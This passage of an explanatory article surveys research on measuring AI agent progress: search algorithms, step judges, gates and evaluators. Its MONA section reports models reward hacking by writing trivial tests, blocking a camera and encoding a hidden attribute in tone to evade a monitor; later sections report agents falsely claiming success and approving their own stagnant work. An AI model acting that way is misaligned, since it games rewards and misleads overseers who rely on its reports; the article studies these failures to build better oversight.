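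In examples from Lu and colleagues, models had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8. One model tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2 = 19 at least three times before it found 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). Another repeated a loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. They then had six models list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. As the number of orderings grew, all six eventually missed some, and the smaller models declined sooner. The strongest models tested, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, date from early 2025, so the experiment doesn't show how large the problem must be before today's models start to fail.

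### When stopping is not allowed

When a goal is to find a set number of things, such as 100 relevant files, each new valid item brings the agent closer, but a duplicate does not. *Push Your Agent* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) uses goals of this kind to study whether agents keep going until they have finished. Its test, PushBench, includes 36 tasks in which an agent must submit 10, 25, 50 or 100 distinct items from the code of three software projects. A hidden checker decides which items are valid.

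Each agent worked under three conditions, with the same tasks and step limits. In the standard condition, it could stop at any time. In the gated condition, a control program prevented it from stopping before it reached the required number. In the tracking condition, the program also recorded what the agent had submitted, removed duplicates, and moved repeated searches on to pages the agent had not seen. The table gives the results for GPT-5.4 in two software frameworks, the researchers' own and LangGraph.

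| Condition | Success, own framework | Duplicates, own framework | Success, LangGraph | Duplicates, LangGraph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 30.6% | 11.2% | 16.7% | 66.3% |
| Gated | 47.2% | 21.6% | 22.2% | 74.3% |
| Tracking | 69.4% | 0% | 77.8% | 0% |

Blocking early stops helped a little, but it also increased the share of duplicates. The same happened in five of the six combinations of model and framework. This is consistent with the gate turning some early stops into wandering. The agents needed a record of what they had already done as well as a rule against stopping.

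A second set of tasks required small pieces of work, such as checking or correcting an entry in a data file. Agents in the standard and gated conditions completed none of these tasks, while tracking raised success to between 25% and 50%. The tracking program steered agents back to unfinished items, so these figures measure the agent and the program together. Tracking also needs a checker that responds while the agent is working, and many tasks don't have one.

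Commercial coding agents also had trouble with larger numbers of items. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Codex CLI with GPT-5.4 solved many of the tasks with 50 items, but only three of nine with 100. Adding a checklist to the prompt did not improve their success. Cai and colleagues also tried agents with a general-purpose memory. These agents solved 72.2% of the retrieval tasks with GPT-5.4, about as many as with tracking, but at most 5.6% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini.

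### Wrong steps and wrong maps

An agent can also look short-sighted or lost because it misunderstands its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026), using GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They gave the model a text map of a grid with walls, asked it for one move at a time, and used a search algorithm to find the optimal moves.

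The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on grids of 7 by 7 cells to 78.7% on grids of 15 by 15. It was 100% on grids without interior walls and 66.6% in mazes. The researchers ended each run at 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, to filter out cases where the agent was stuck going back and forth. The results are therefore better evidence about single choices than about how long an agent might wander.

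The model handled necessary detours well, succeeding in all 100 runs where it had to fetch a key to open a door. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Fetching a key looks like progress, perhaps because keys are useful in most games the model has read about.

The researchers trained a small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. Depending on the size of the grid, between 42% and 74% of the model's wrong moves would have been optimal if that map had been correct. An agent like this needs better information about its surroundings, which a stricter or looser step test would not provide.

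The figures probably overstate how often the model had the wrong map. The probe identified only about 70% of cells correctly, and the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, so some of the errors must come from the probe. With only four possible moves, some matches would also occur by chance.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves. It got the first move right 40.3% of the time using activity from before the model reasoned, and 53.9% using activity from afterwards. Its accuracy at getting all of the first four moves right fell from 13% before reasoning to 9% after, compared with 0.4% for guessing. The gain on the next move and the loss over the longer sequence fit the description of step-by-step reasoning as greedy, but the probe read only three tokens at a time, and the model may have represented longer plans elsewhere.

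### Raising the estimate of a disappointing state

An agent with a rough progress measure can't avoid every wrong turn, but it can correct the measure as it goes. Korf (1990), in *Real-Time Heuristic Search*, introduced a method for this called Learning Real-Time A*, or LRTA*. The agent stores an estimate h(s) of the remaining distance for each state. Bulitko and Lee (2011), in *Learning in Real-Time Search*, describe what it does in each state s:

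1. For each neighbouring state s′, add the cost of moving there to the estimate there, c(s, s′) + h(s′).
2. If the smallest of these sums is greater than h(s), raise h(s) to that sum.
3. Move to the neighbour with the smallest sum.

In *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search* (Huntley and Bulitko, 2013), plain hill-climbing makes no such corrections and fails if no neighbour has a lower estimate.

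Suppose five rooms lie in a row, the goal is room 5, and each move counts as 1. The estimates for rooms 1 to 5 are 2, 1, 2, 1 and 0. The agent starts in room 2, which is a local minimum because both neighbouring rooms have a higher estimate. Hill-climbing would stop immediately. The table shows what LRTA* does if it goes left when two sums are equal.

| Move | Room | Old estimate | Smallest sum | New estimate | Next room |
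|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The true distance goes 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, which looks like wandering. But by the time the agent returns to room 2, it has learned that room 1 leads nowhere and has raised its estimates for both rooms to their true distances. An auditor who sees a revisit should therefore check whether the agent's record changed between the two visits.

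LRTA* can't go around in circles forever if every move costs 1 and the estimates start as whole numbers no higher than the true distances. Its update rule never raises an estimate above the true distance, so each estimate can rise only a limited number of times, and with finitely many states the changes must eventually stop. From then on, each move takes the agent to a state whose estimate is at least 1 lower, so it must eventually reach the goal.

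This assumes that the agent can reach the goal from every state. If the agent has broken its only mug, raising estimates can't help it. *Real-time Cost-algebraic Heuristic Search* (Thomas and Ruml, 2025) makes the same assumption in a more general proof, along with positive costs and a finite number of states.

The method can recover from putting down the cold mug. If the agent starts with FF's relaxed plan lengths as its estimates, going to the microwave and placing the cold mug look equally good at first, so it might place the mug. It would then walk to the microwave without the mug, raise its estimates, return, and pick the mug up again. After that, going to the microwave with the mug has the smallest sum, and the agent finishes in eight actions instead of four.

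Recovery can take much longer in a larger task. Sturtevant and Bulitko, in *Reaching the Goal in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, give an upper limit of n(n − 1)/2 moves for n states, which is 10 for the five rooms. They also prove that the number of moves can grow faster than the number of states when the estimates are inaccurate and the agent makes unlucky choices between equal sums. The agent then visits the same states more and more often, which researchers call scrubbing.

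Looking further ahead reduces how far an agent travels. Bulitko and Lee ran the search algorithm LRTA* on 1,000 route-finding problems on maps from a computer game, repeating each problem until the algorithm's distance estimates stopped changing. Increasing the lookahead from one move to nine reduced the average total travel from 9,346 to 4,423, but increased the delay before the first move from 0.05 to 0.92 milliseconds.

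A language-model agent could use the same method only if it recognised when it had returned to an earlier state. The record in PushBench's tracking condition provides a simple way to do this, since it marks each item and search page as used or unused.

### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Short-sightedness can also be a safeguard. An agent trained for reward over many steps may learn a plan that scores highly in a way its designers didn't want, and no single step may reveal the problem. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", proposes a training method that removes the incentive to learn such plans.

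In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action can earn credit for rewards that come much later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is an overseer's judgement, made without seeing the outcome, of how useful the action will be later. In the mug task, an overseer might give 0.8 to the trip to the microwave and 0.1 to the cold placement. The agent would learn to make the trip, although its training on that step takes no account of the heating that follows. The foresight comes from the overseer.

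Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, earning a reward when the code passed those tests. It also earned a reward for writing correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that even bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set.

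In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way never mentioned it but conveyed it through the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, this model's performance dropped sharply, while the model trained with MONA was unaffected.

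The third was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the run when it detected a box going in. Agents trained to maximise reward over many steps learned to block the camera with one box so they could collect the reward twice. The agent trained with MONA pushed in one box, as intended.

MONA does not prevent cheating that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that hard-coded the expected answers. An agent also has an incentive to make an action look more useful to the overseer than it is. Steps therefore have to be small enough for the overseer to judge.

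The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. When the researchers based it on the result after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signals returned. Setlur and colleagues' measure of progress, the change in a separate policy's chance of success, has the same problem. It is more accurate than an overseer's guess, but it also rewards a step that sets up a trick the other policy will complete.

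An agent trained with MONA can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts thought was a blunder until later in the match. An overseer would probably have rejected it. In January 2025, they did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because they thought designers could still detect and correct most cheating in other ways.

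A designer can also compromise by training on the rewards of the next few steps and using approval for everything after that. In the camera task, an agent with inaccurate approval needed a longer training horizon to push in the box at all, but it learned to block the camera if the horizon was too long. An intermediate horizon gave the intended behaviour even with very inaccurate approval, but the researchers could identify it only because they already knew what the cheating looked like.

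## Asking a language model whether a step helped

A designer can use a language model as the overseer in MONA, as a gate, or as an auditor. The scores then depend heavily on whether the designer shows the model the record up to the action or the whole attempt, and on whether the designer asks if the task will succeed or if the action helped.

### One model in three roles

Liu and colleagues, who studied the cold mug, compared these choices in November 2026 by giving the same models three roles. As an actor, a model chose the next action from a list. As a judge, it scored actions in recorded attempts from 0 to 1. As a teacher, it scored a smaller model's actions during that model's training.

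The researchers tested six models. JEV, Perplexity's Decider v1.2 and OpenAI's GPT Decisions are decision models, which return a choice or a score instead of text. The other three were ordinary language models that answered the same questions. Two were versions of Qwen3.8-27B, the model Perplexity made Decider from. One version wrote out its probabilities, and for the other they read the probabilities of the possible answers directly. The sixth model was GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI built GPT Decisions on.

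The table shows how often each model completed tasks in the simulated household ALFWorld as an actor.

| Actor | All tasks | Placing two objects in either order | Heating an object, then placing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 42.9% | 70.8% | 18.8% |
| Decider v1.2 | 63.6% | 83.3% | 18.8% |
| GPT Decisions | 52.9% | 62.5% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, written probabilities | 49.3% | 79.2% | 31.2% |
| Qwen, direct probabilities | 45.0% | 75.0% | 6.2% |
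| GPT-6 Luna | 34.3% | 37.5% | 0.0% |

The easier part of the goal led all six models away from the step that had to come first, and deleting that part moved them all back towards the required step. Reminding the models to consider dependencies changed success by only −2.8 to +5.2 percentage points. An example about heating a mug before placing it raised one Qwen version's success from 41.7% to 58.3% but lowered Decider's from 89.7% to 85.3%. Liu and colleagues think rewriting the goal as ordered subgoals is more promising than adding instructions.

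### Two questions about the same action

The models judged an action by answering two questions. One was how likely the agent was to finish in the remaining steps if it took the action and then continued as before (the success question). The other was whether the action had made a useful contribution to the goal (the contribution question). The researchers removed success labels from the records but kept the agent's observations.

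They used 462 attempts, each with at least one action that achieved a subgoal and one that changed nothing. JEV saw the whole record and gave these average scores:

| Question | Achieved a subgoal | Other actions | Changed nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the task succeed? | 0.632 | 0.604 | 0.577 |
| Did the action help? | 0.659 | 0.440 | 0.298 |

Within a single attempt, actions that achieved a subgoal scored 0.36 higher than empty ones on the contribution question, but only 0.05 higher on the success question. The gap was larger on the contribution question for all six judges. A judge that has seen how an attempt ended can give the same answer to the success question for every action in it.

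JEV's scores also changed when it was given more of the record. The researchers took attempts in which the agent had stood at the destination with an untreated object and later succeeded. JEV's average score for the first action from that point was 0.41 when it was given only the record so far, and 0.59 when it was given the whole record. In a wider test on 2,849 actions, adding only an action's immediate result moved the action by an average of 1.95 places in JEV's ranking of the attempt's actions, while adding the whole record moved it by 3.30. Adding the immediate result may make JEV's judgment worse, as it did for the premature placement of the mug.

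### Using the scores for training

Liu and colleagues then used JEV to teach a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the actions in the more successful attempts. The researchers added JEV's scores to this signal:

credit for an action = credit for the outcome + 0.5 × (action's score − average score in the group).

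The table shows the success of the trained models in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated shop where the agent must find a product and select the right options before buying it.

| Training signal | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Record so far, "Will it succeed?" | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Record so far, "Did it help?" | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole record, "Will it succeed?" | 69.3% | 68.3% |
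| Whole record, "Did it help?" | 82.9% | 71.4% |

The best signal helped most on the tasks JEV was worst at performing itself, which require cleaning, heating or cooling an object first. The model trained with that signal succeeded on 86.8% of these tasks, compared with 14.7% for JEV. It also finished sooner, completing 74.5% of the household tasks within 20 actions, compared with 63.6% to 69.5% for the other three scored versions. Querying JEV cost $22 to $30 per training run.

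The figures for outcome-only training come from an earlier paper, so small differences from them mean little. The four scored versions are easier to compare with each other, and among them, showing the model the whole record helped only when it was asked the right question.

### What remains for a gate

A gate has to decide before the rest of the record exists. In training, the contribution question lost its advantage when JEV saw only the record so far, and the two questions did about equally well. Training on these scores still beat outcome-only training in both environments, so they contain some useful information. But training spreads the effect of a wrong score over many attempts, whereas a gate acts on each score immediately. With a cut-off of 0.5, a gate would reject an action that scored 0.41, JEV's average for those first actions, although all of those attempts later succeeded. Liu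 and colleagues also consider decision models less suited to filtering actions as they happen.

One remedy is to train a gate to predict how a judge would label a step with hindsight. In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model read complete successful attempts and label each action as critical, exploratory or noisy. Critical actions closed an important gap, exploratory ones reduced uncertainty or tested a plausible route, and noisy ones made little progress or led in the wrong direction. They then trained a second model to predict these labels from only the history and the proposed action. The exploratory label protects information-gathering steps that a cruder test would reject.

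On 3,000 decisions from web search, command-line work and software engineering, the trained gate scored 70.5% on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives the three labels equal weight. The best untrained model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 59.9%. The trained gate scored lowest on search, at 60.9%. The correct answers also came from models, which had the benefit of hindsight, so these scores measure agreement with another model's labels.

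The same trained model also rewrote the reasoning and action of any step it labelled noisy. Sun and colleagues tested this with a fixed agent on BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and Doc2Repo (building software from documentation).

| What happened to proposed actions | BrowseComp | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Doc2Repo |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 40.9 | 37.1 | 42.8 |
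| Trained gate, agent proposes again | 36.2 | 40.4 | 42.8 |
| Random gate, trained model rewrites | 44.1 | 40.8 | 43.9 |
| Trained gate, trained model rewrites | 48.1 | 48.3 | 48.9 |

Random interventions produced between a fifth and nearly half of the full gain, so a good part of the benefit came from the rewriting itself. Asking the agent for another proposal made it perform worse at search and did not change its performance at building software. A more accurate gate therefore helps little if the agent has nothing better to propose, which was also the problem with Simon's revived program.

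### Comparing actions before taking one

The designer has to set a cut-off for accepting an action when the judge sees only one at a time. If the agent proposes several actions at once, the judge only has to pick the best. *Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this approach for agents that call outside software tools.

The agent's own preference was an unreliable guide to which tool to use next. In 49% of the situations where past attempts had used different tools next, the agent preferred a tool with a lower success rate than an alternative. If there were only two tools each time, a coin toss would do about as well. Backing up after a failure was no better, because 95% of failed attempts were still unrecoverable after the agent backed up one step, and 76% after four.

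The quantity to estimate is the chance that the agent completes the task if it uses tool a in situation s:

V(s, a) = P(success | s, a).

A single record can't supply this comparison, because it shows only what followed the chosen tool. Li and colleagues built pairs of choices from three sources. They compared success rates in matching situations from past attempts, ran a simulator that randomly set the reliability of tools and of the transitions between them based on those attempts, and had a language model predict what would follow each choice. They trained their estimator on each choice's value and on the difference between the two values.

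The difference needs its own training signal because small errors in the values can reverse a choice. If the true chances are 0.7 and 0.6, estimates of 0.8 and 0.7 still favour the right tool, but estimates of 0.6 and 0.7 favour the wrong one, even though every estimate is off by 0.1. When the researchers left out the training on differences, average task success fell from 49.7% to 41.9%.

The full method beat the strongest alternative by an average of 9.9 points across three sets of tasks and two small models. GPT-4o, an older language model, classified each attempt as a success or failure, so this result also depends partly on a model's judgment.

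Comparing candidate steps always produces a winner, even when every candidate is bad. A designer can reduce the risk of choosing a bad step by including doing nothing and asking the user a question among the candidates.

### Scores that need no opinion

The designer can also measure a step's effect instead of asking a model for its opinion. In 2024, Setlur and colleagues measured how much each line of a solution changed a separate prover's chance of success. This is straightforward in mathematics, where the prover can restart from any line as often as necessary, but an agent that has sent an e-mail or deleted a file can't return to the earlier state and try again.

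Even with a perfect simulator, small changes take many runs to detect. When the chance of success is near 50%, it takes about 200 runs starting before the step and 200 starting after it for a 10-point improvement to be twice its standard error.

Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, describe a score that needs no extra runs. Many language models go through reinforcement learning that rewards good results but penalises the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself, called the reference model. Let π(a|s) be the probability that the trained model gives action a in state s, and π₀(a|s) the probability under the reference model. For each action, the training adds the reward and subtracts

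β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. If the training has found the best possible policy under this rule, the two models' probabilities reveal the advantage of every action. The derivation has five steps:

1. Let V(s) be the highest total, rewards minus penalties, that the agent can expect from state s. Taking action a first is worth Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + the average of V over the possible next states.
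2. In each state, the best policy therefore maximises Σ π(a|s) [Q(s, a) − β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))], with probabilities that sum to 1.
3. Solving this gives π(a|s) = π₀(a|s) e^(Q(s, a)/β) / Z(s), where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1.
4. Taking logarithms gives β log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s)) = Q(s, a) − β log Z(s).
5. Putting this back into the sum in step 2 cancels Q and leaves V(s) = β log Z(s). The right-hand side of step 4 is therefore Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the advantage.

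Oh and colleagues call the result the progress advantage. It remains valid when actions have uncertain outcomes, because Q and V already average over those outcomes.

Here is how it might work for the mug, with made-up probabilities and β = 1:

| Action | Reference model | Trained model | Progress advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cold mug | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.34 |
| Go to the microwave | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
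| Wait | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 |

Placing the cold mug would still be the trained model's most likely action, but the microwave action scores highest because training raised its probability the most.

The best action scores above zero here, unlike in the earlier definition of advantage, because V subtracts the penalty for departing from the reference model. For the same reason, actions that the trained model proposes score above zero on average (0.32 in this example). A gate that rejected only negative scores could let most proposals through, so the scores are more useful for comparing candidates than for rejecting them.

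The derivation assumes that training reached its optimum and that the reference model gave every action some probability. The optimum and the correct reference model are both hard to confirm because developers rarely release their intermediate models. Oh and colleagues mostly used the public base model as a substitute for the reference model. They also had to combine token scores into a score for each step. The theory supports adding them, but using the average or an extreme value often worked better, and the best choice varied by task.

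In a controlled experiment on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the correct reference was known, and the score picked a successful attempt out of 128 for every starting position tested. When the base model replaced that reference, the score beat random selection by only 4.1 points. The choice of reference therefore matters a lot, and a designer usually can't check whether it is correct.

On four sets of agent tasks, Oh and colleagues used the score to choose the best of eight attempts. Compared with choosing at random, this raised average success from 33.1% to 38.8% for a small Gemma model and from 54.7% to 62.1% for a small Qwen model. These results use the best way of combining tokens for each setting, so they are somewhat optimistic. The score was less reliable at predicting whether a single attempt had succeeded. In simulated airline customer service, it did better on average than Claude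 Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge, but there were only 50 tasks and the margins of error were wide. Sonnet was clearly better in retail.

A gate can compute this score before the action happens if it has the probabilities from both models. But the score reflects the reward the developer used in training, so if that reward favoured answers that merely looked good, the score will too.

### Estimating progress afterwards

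The designer can also have an agent estimate what percentage of the task it has completed. Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, found that asking for this estimate before each action made agents worse at shopping in WebShop. DeepSeek's success rate fell from 57.4% to 53.5%, and GPT-5.1's fell from 42.8% to 36.3%. In one case, the model mistook an available colour for a selected one and estimated that the task was 80% complete.

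The researchers then had each model annotate finished attempts whose outcome was known, and used these annotations as examples. In the colour case, the estimate dropped to 45%, and success rose to 59.6% for DeepSeek and 47.3% for GPT-5.1. But examples with random percentages and invented reasons also gave success rates of 57.8% and 45.3%, so more than half of GPT-5.1's improvement didn't depend on sensible estimates.

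Ma and colleagues built a training method on the same idea. After each attempt, the agent learns the outcome and estimates its progress p at every step again. Each step then earns a reward proportional to

p(next step) − p(this step).

An additional reward encourages the estimates made during the task to match the later ones. On WebShop, average success rose by 5.8 to 11.6 points for three sizes of Qwen model, compared with a version that only had to state its progress. Some of this gain came from initial training on examples that another model had annotated. The retrospective rewards accounted for about 4.7 to 6.6 points, judging by each version's best result.

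The reward resembles the change in a potential function. An agent can't gain that kind of reward by going in circles, but the theorem that guarantees this assumes each state has a fixed score. Here the agent supplies the scores and could inflate them.

Telling the judge the outcome also makes the estimates hard to check. The trained agents gave higher estimates throughout successful attempts than throughout failed ones, by as much as 31.6 points. A judge could produce such a gap just by lowering every estimate in a failed attempt, including those for useful steps. To guard against this, Liu and colleagues' contribution question includes an instruction not to let the outcome decide the answer.

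### When the current view is not enough

Some errors come from missing information about the past. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that estimate a robot's progress from video, using 24 tasks in which the current image doesn't show how much the robot has done. In one task, the robot had to press the same button eight times. The images after the second and sixth presses may look identical, although the task is 25% complete in one and 75% complete in the other. If they do, a model that sees only the current image must give both the same estimate, so its average error on the two is at least 25 percentage points.

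Even with access to the history, which for some models included the whole video, the models' average errors ranged from 15.6 to 31.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. When the researchers replaced the general instruction with a description of the current subtask that included the relevant fact from the past, the errors fell by 77% to 82%, to between 3.4 and 6.7.

That figure is an upper limit on how much context can help, because people wrote the descriptions and marked where each subtask began and ended. The researchers also started each estimate from the true progress at that point. When they started from the model's own previous estimate instead, the improvement ranged from 7% to 70%.

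ProgressCompass is designed to supply the context automatically. One vision-language model names the current subtask and describes what the images should show once the robot has finished it. The progress model scores progress on that subtask, another model checks for the expected result, and a controller moves on to the next subtask only after the check passes. This reduced the average error of one progress model from 25.4 to 9.3.

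When Zhang and colleagues withheld the description of the expected result from the checking model, the error rose to 17.5, and the number of videos that got stuck on an unconfirmed subtask rose from 7 to 40 out of 120. This supports the earlier advice to record what a step should produce before taking it. Text agents face similar problems with repeated searches and undone edits, but their records are easier to turn into a list of completed items.

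### A query to start from

For an audit, the designer can adapt Liu and colleagues' contribution question as follows:

```
Goal: a heated mug on the table.
Record: all observations and actions, numbered, without success labels.
Known facts: subgoals finished, subgoals undone, repetitions so far.
Judge only action 8. Did it make a useful contribution to the goal?
Give credit if a later useful action depended on it.
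Give credit for a check if its answer could have changed the next choice.
A later failure does not cancel a useful action, and a later success
does not excuse a needless one.
Answer with a number from 0 to 1.
```

Liu and colleagues tested the basic question and the warning about later success and failure. The list of known facts and the two instructions about giving credit are additions to what they tested, so the designer should first try the query on some hand-labelled attempts. Finding a bad judge this way takes much less time and compute than finding it after a training run.

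A gate needs a different query, which should list the subgoals in order and offer several candidate actions. The model should choose the action that best serves the first unfinished subgoal and predict what the agent will observe if that action works. The model can reassess the choice with the audit query once the consequences are known.

Even with the whole record, the original question produces errors. JEV still gave placing the mug too early a higher score than the necessary trip to the microwave, so neither a cut-off nor a ranking based on its scores would judge both actions correctly.

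Liu and colleagues also measured how often a judge's ranking missed relevant actions. If an attempt contained four actions that achieved subgoals, for example, they checked how many were among the judge's four highest scores. Decider missed 36.5% of such actions. For empty actions, they checked the lowest scores instead. Decider missed 57.1% of these, and the Qwen version that wrote out its probabilities missed 80.8%. An auditor should therefore detect empty actions by comparing the states before and after them where possible, and use the language model for steps whose purpose becomes clear only later. The attempts had at most 30 actions, so the error rates may differ for an agent that works for hours.

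## Checking progress against the world instead of the agent's report

A language model that judges an agent's steps usually sees only the record of what the agent did, observed and wrote. That record is enough if it contains proof of success, such as a test result. But if the goal is to get more people to sign up for a website, the record doesn't show how visitors will respond to a new page. A better judge can't supply that evidence, so the source of the evidence can matter more than the quality of the judge.

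### An agent that reported progress every time

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested this by keeping the agent the same and changing only the evaluator that approved its work. The agent edited a web app's landing page, signup steps and marketing text to increase signups. After each change, a simulator counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors would sign up, based on whether the page had a clear signup button, the size of the page, the number of signup steps and the length of the text.

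The simulator ran on a separate network that the agent could not reach. Before every run, the researchers confirmed this by checking that their own program could fetch a secret string from that network and the agent could not.

In each cycle the agent proposed a change, and the evaluator accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the program restored the last accepted version. There were three evaluators:

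- The agent itself. The program accepted any change if the agent had edited files and explained why the change would help.
- A stronger model acting as a judge. It read the agent's summary, the complete files, the differences from the current version and its own earlier verdicts. Its instructions told it to demand evidence, reject by default and beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
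- An outside check, which accepted a change only if the simulator counted more signups.

Each evaluator supervised three runs of six cycles. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of them brought none. The table gives averages over the three runs, which started from 33.3 signups.

| Evaluator | Accepted, of changes that brought no gain | Accepted, of real improvements | Highest signups | Final signups |
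|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent itself | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 40% | 62.5% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Outside check | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Over 18 cycles, the judge accepted 4 of the 10 changes it should have rejected (40%) and rejected 3 of the 8 real improvements (37.5%). Only 56% of the changes it accepted were improvements, compared with 44% of all the changes it reviewed.

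The judge's reasons were sensible. It accepted a redesigned page header with a list of benefits because the page looked cleaner, but signups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites over suspected broken links, though they raised signups by 15 and 16. The judge could calculate the page's size from the files, but not how much size mattered to these visitors.

In a control task, the judge could tell from the files whether the agent had succeeded. The app needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three signup steps, and 40 to 80 words of text. The judge made no false acceptances, but when the agent evaluated itself, half of the accepted changes still achieved nothing. In an earlier version of the control, the judge saw only part of its input, and 17% of the changes it accepted were useless. The control was also an easier task, with only five requirements to check, which may explain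 some of the difference.

The outside check apparently helped mostly by blocking bad changes, rather than by giving the agent numbers to learn from. When the researchers told the agent only whether the check had accepted a change, final signups averaged 110.0, compared with 113.0 when they gave it the numbers.

This was a pilot study with one agent model, one judge and one open-ended task. The outside check had perfect scores and ended at its highest point by definition. The size of the judge's errors depends on the simulator, and the judge would have looked better if the simulated visitors had been designed to respond to testimonials. Unlike the simulated signups, real ones also arrive late and vary by chance. The direction of the result is still plausible. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which about two thirds of the ideas that experts found promising failed to help.

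They also describe a real web service whose agent ran for six weeks and judged its own cycles. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and traffic stayed flat or at zero. The agent detected the stagnation but continued, because its rule rewarded new analysis, and an analysis of the stagnation counted as new. This is a single uncontrolled case, but it shows how an agent can count analyzing a problem as progress toward solving it.

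### Confident claims of success

Agents also claim to have finished tasks when they have not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 customer-service attempts by eight model families. A program had compared the final state of each attempt with the required one. In 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, the agent ended by claiming success, for example by saying that a refund was on its way when the database contained no refund.

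The figure was only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone independently. That suggests a second observer helps, although the telecom tasks differed in other ways.

Advani then asked five models to detect the false claims, using several prompts. The chance that a model found a randomly chosen false success more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one never exceeded 0.65, even with the full task specification. Guessing would give 0.5. Confident closing language made the models more likely to believe the agent, whether or not it had succeeded.

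A simple word-frequency classifier, trained on attempts with known outcomes, reached 0.83 on unseen tasks, so the record contained some evidence that the judges failed to use. But the classifier had learned how these agents write when they are wrong. An agent trained to get past it could change its wording without doing any more of the work.

A judge given screenshots can still misjudge progress. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that missed successful changes, such as the deletion of an item from a database, because nothing on the screen showed them. Other judges accepted a screen that only looked like the right one.

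### Can an agent say how far it has come?

A designer might hope to use the agent's progress reports only to decide whether it should continue. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested such reports in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, using telecom tasks from the same benchmark. The agent had to end every message to the customer with one of four tags: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but the task is unfinished, or completed.

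Before reading the agent's tag, a program found the correct one by replaying the conversation up to that message in a fresh copy of the environment and reading the resulting state. The state can't show whether an agent that hasn't acted yet has enough information, so the researchers accepted either of the first two tags in that case.

Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks left out the tag at least 90% of the time. The table shows how often five of the others reported the correct stage.

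| Model | Before acting | During the work | After completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100% | 48.1% |

The older models failed in the middle. Among the models whose reports were worst there, 82% to 90% of the well-formed wrong tags named a stage that had already passed, and the rest marked the task complete too early. A program that reads an outdated tag will let the agent continue, but a false completion tag can end the task before it is done.

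The newer models tended not to report completion at the end. GPT-6 Astra never reported it at the 42 points where it had fixed the problem but the customer had not yet confirmed the fix, or at the 18 points where it had handed the customer over to a human. It may have treated "completed" as meaning that the customer's problem was solved, which is reasonable, so part of its low score may reflect the researchers' definition.

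Both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also wrapped tags in a data format that the original scoring program couldn't read. The table shows their accuracy after the researchers removed this wrapper. With the wrapper, GPT-6 Astra scored zero at every stage, and a control program expecting a plain tag would have received no report.

The researchers tried several remedies on scripted conversations, in which most failures were missing reports or tool calls made in place of a report:

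- Telling the model the true stage made little difference. It can correct a wrong report but not a missing one.
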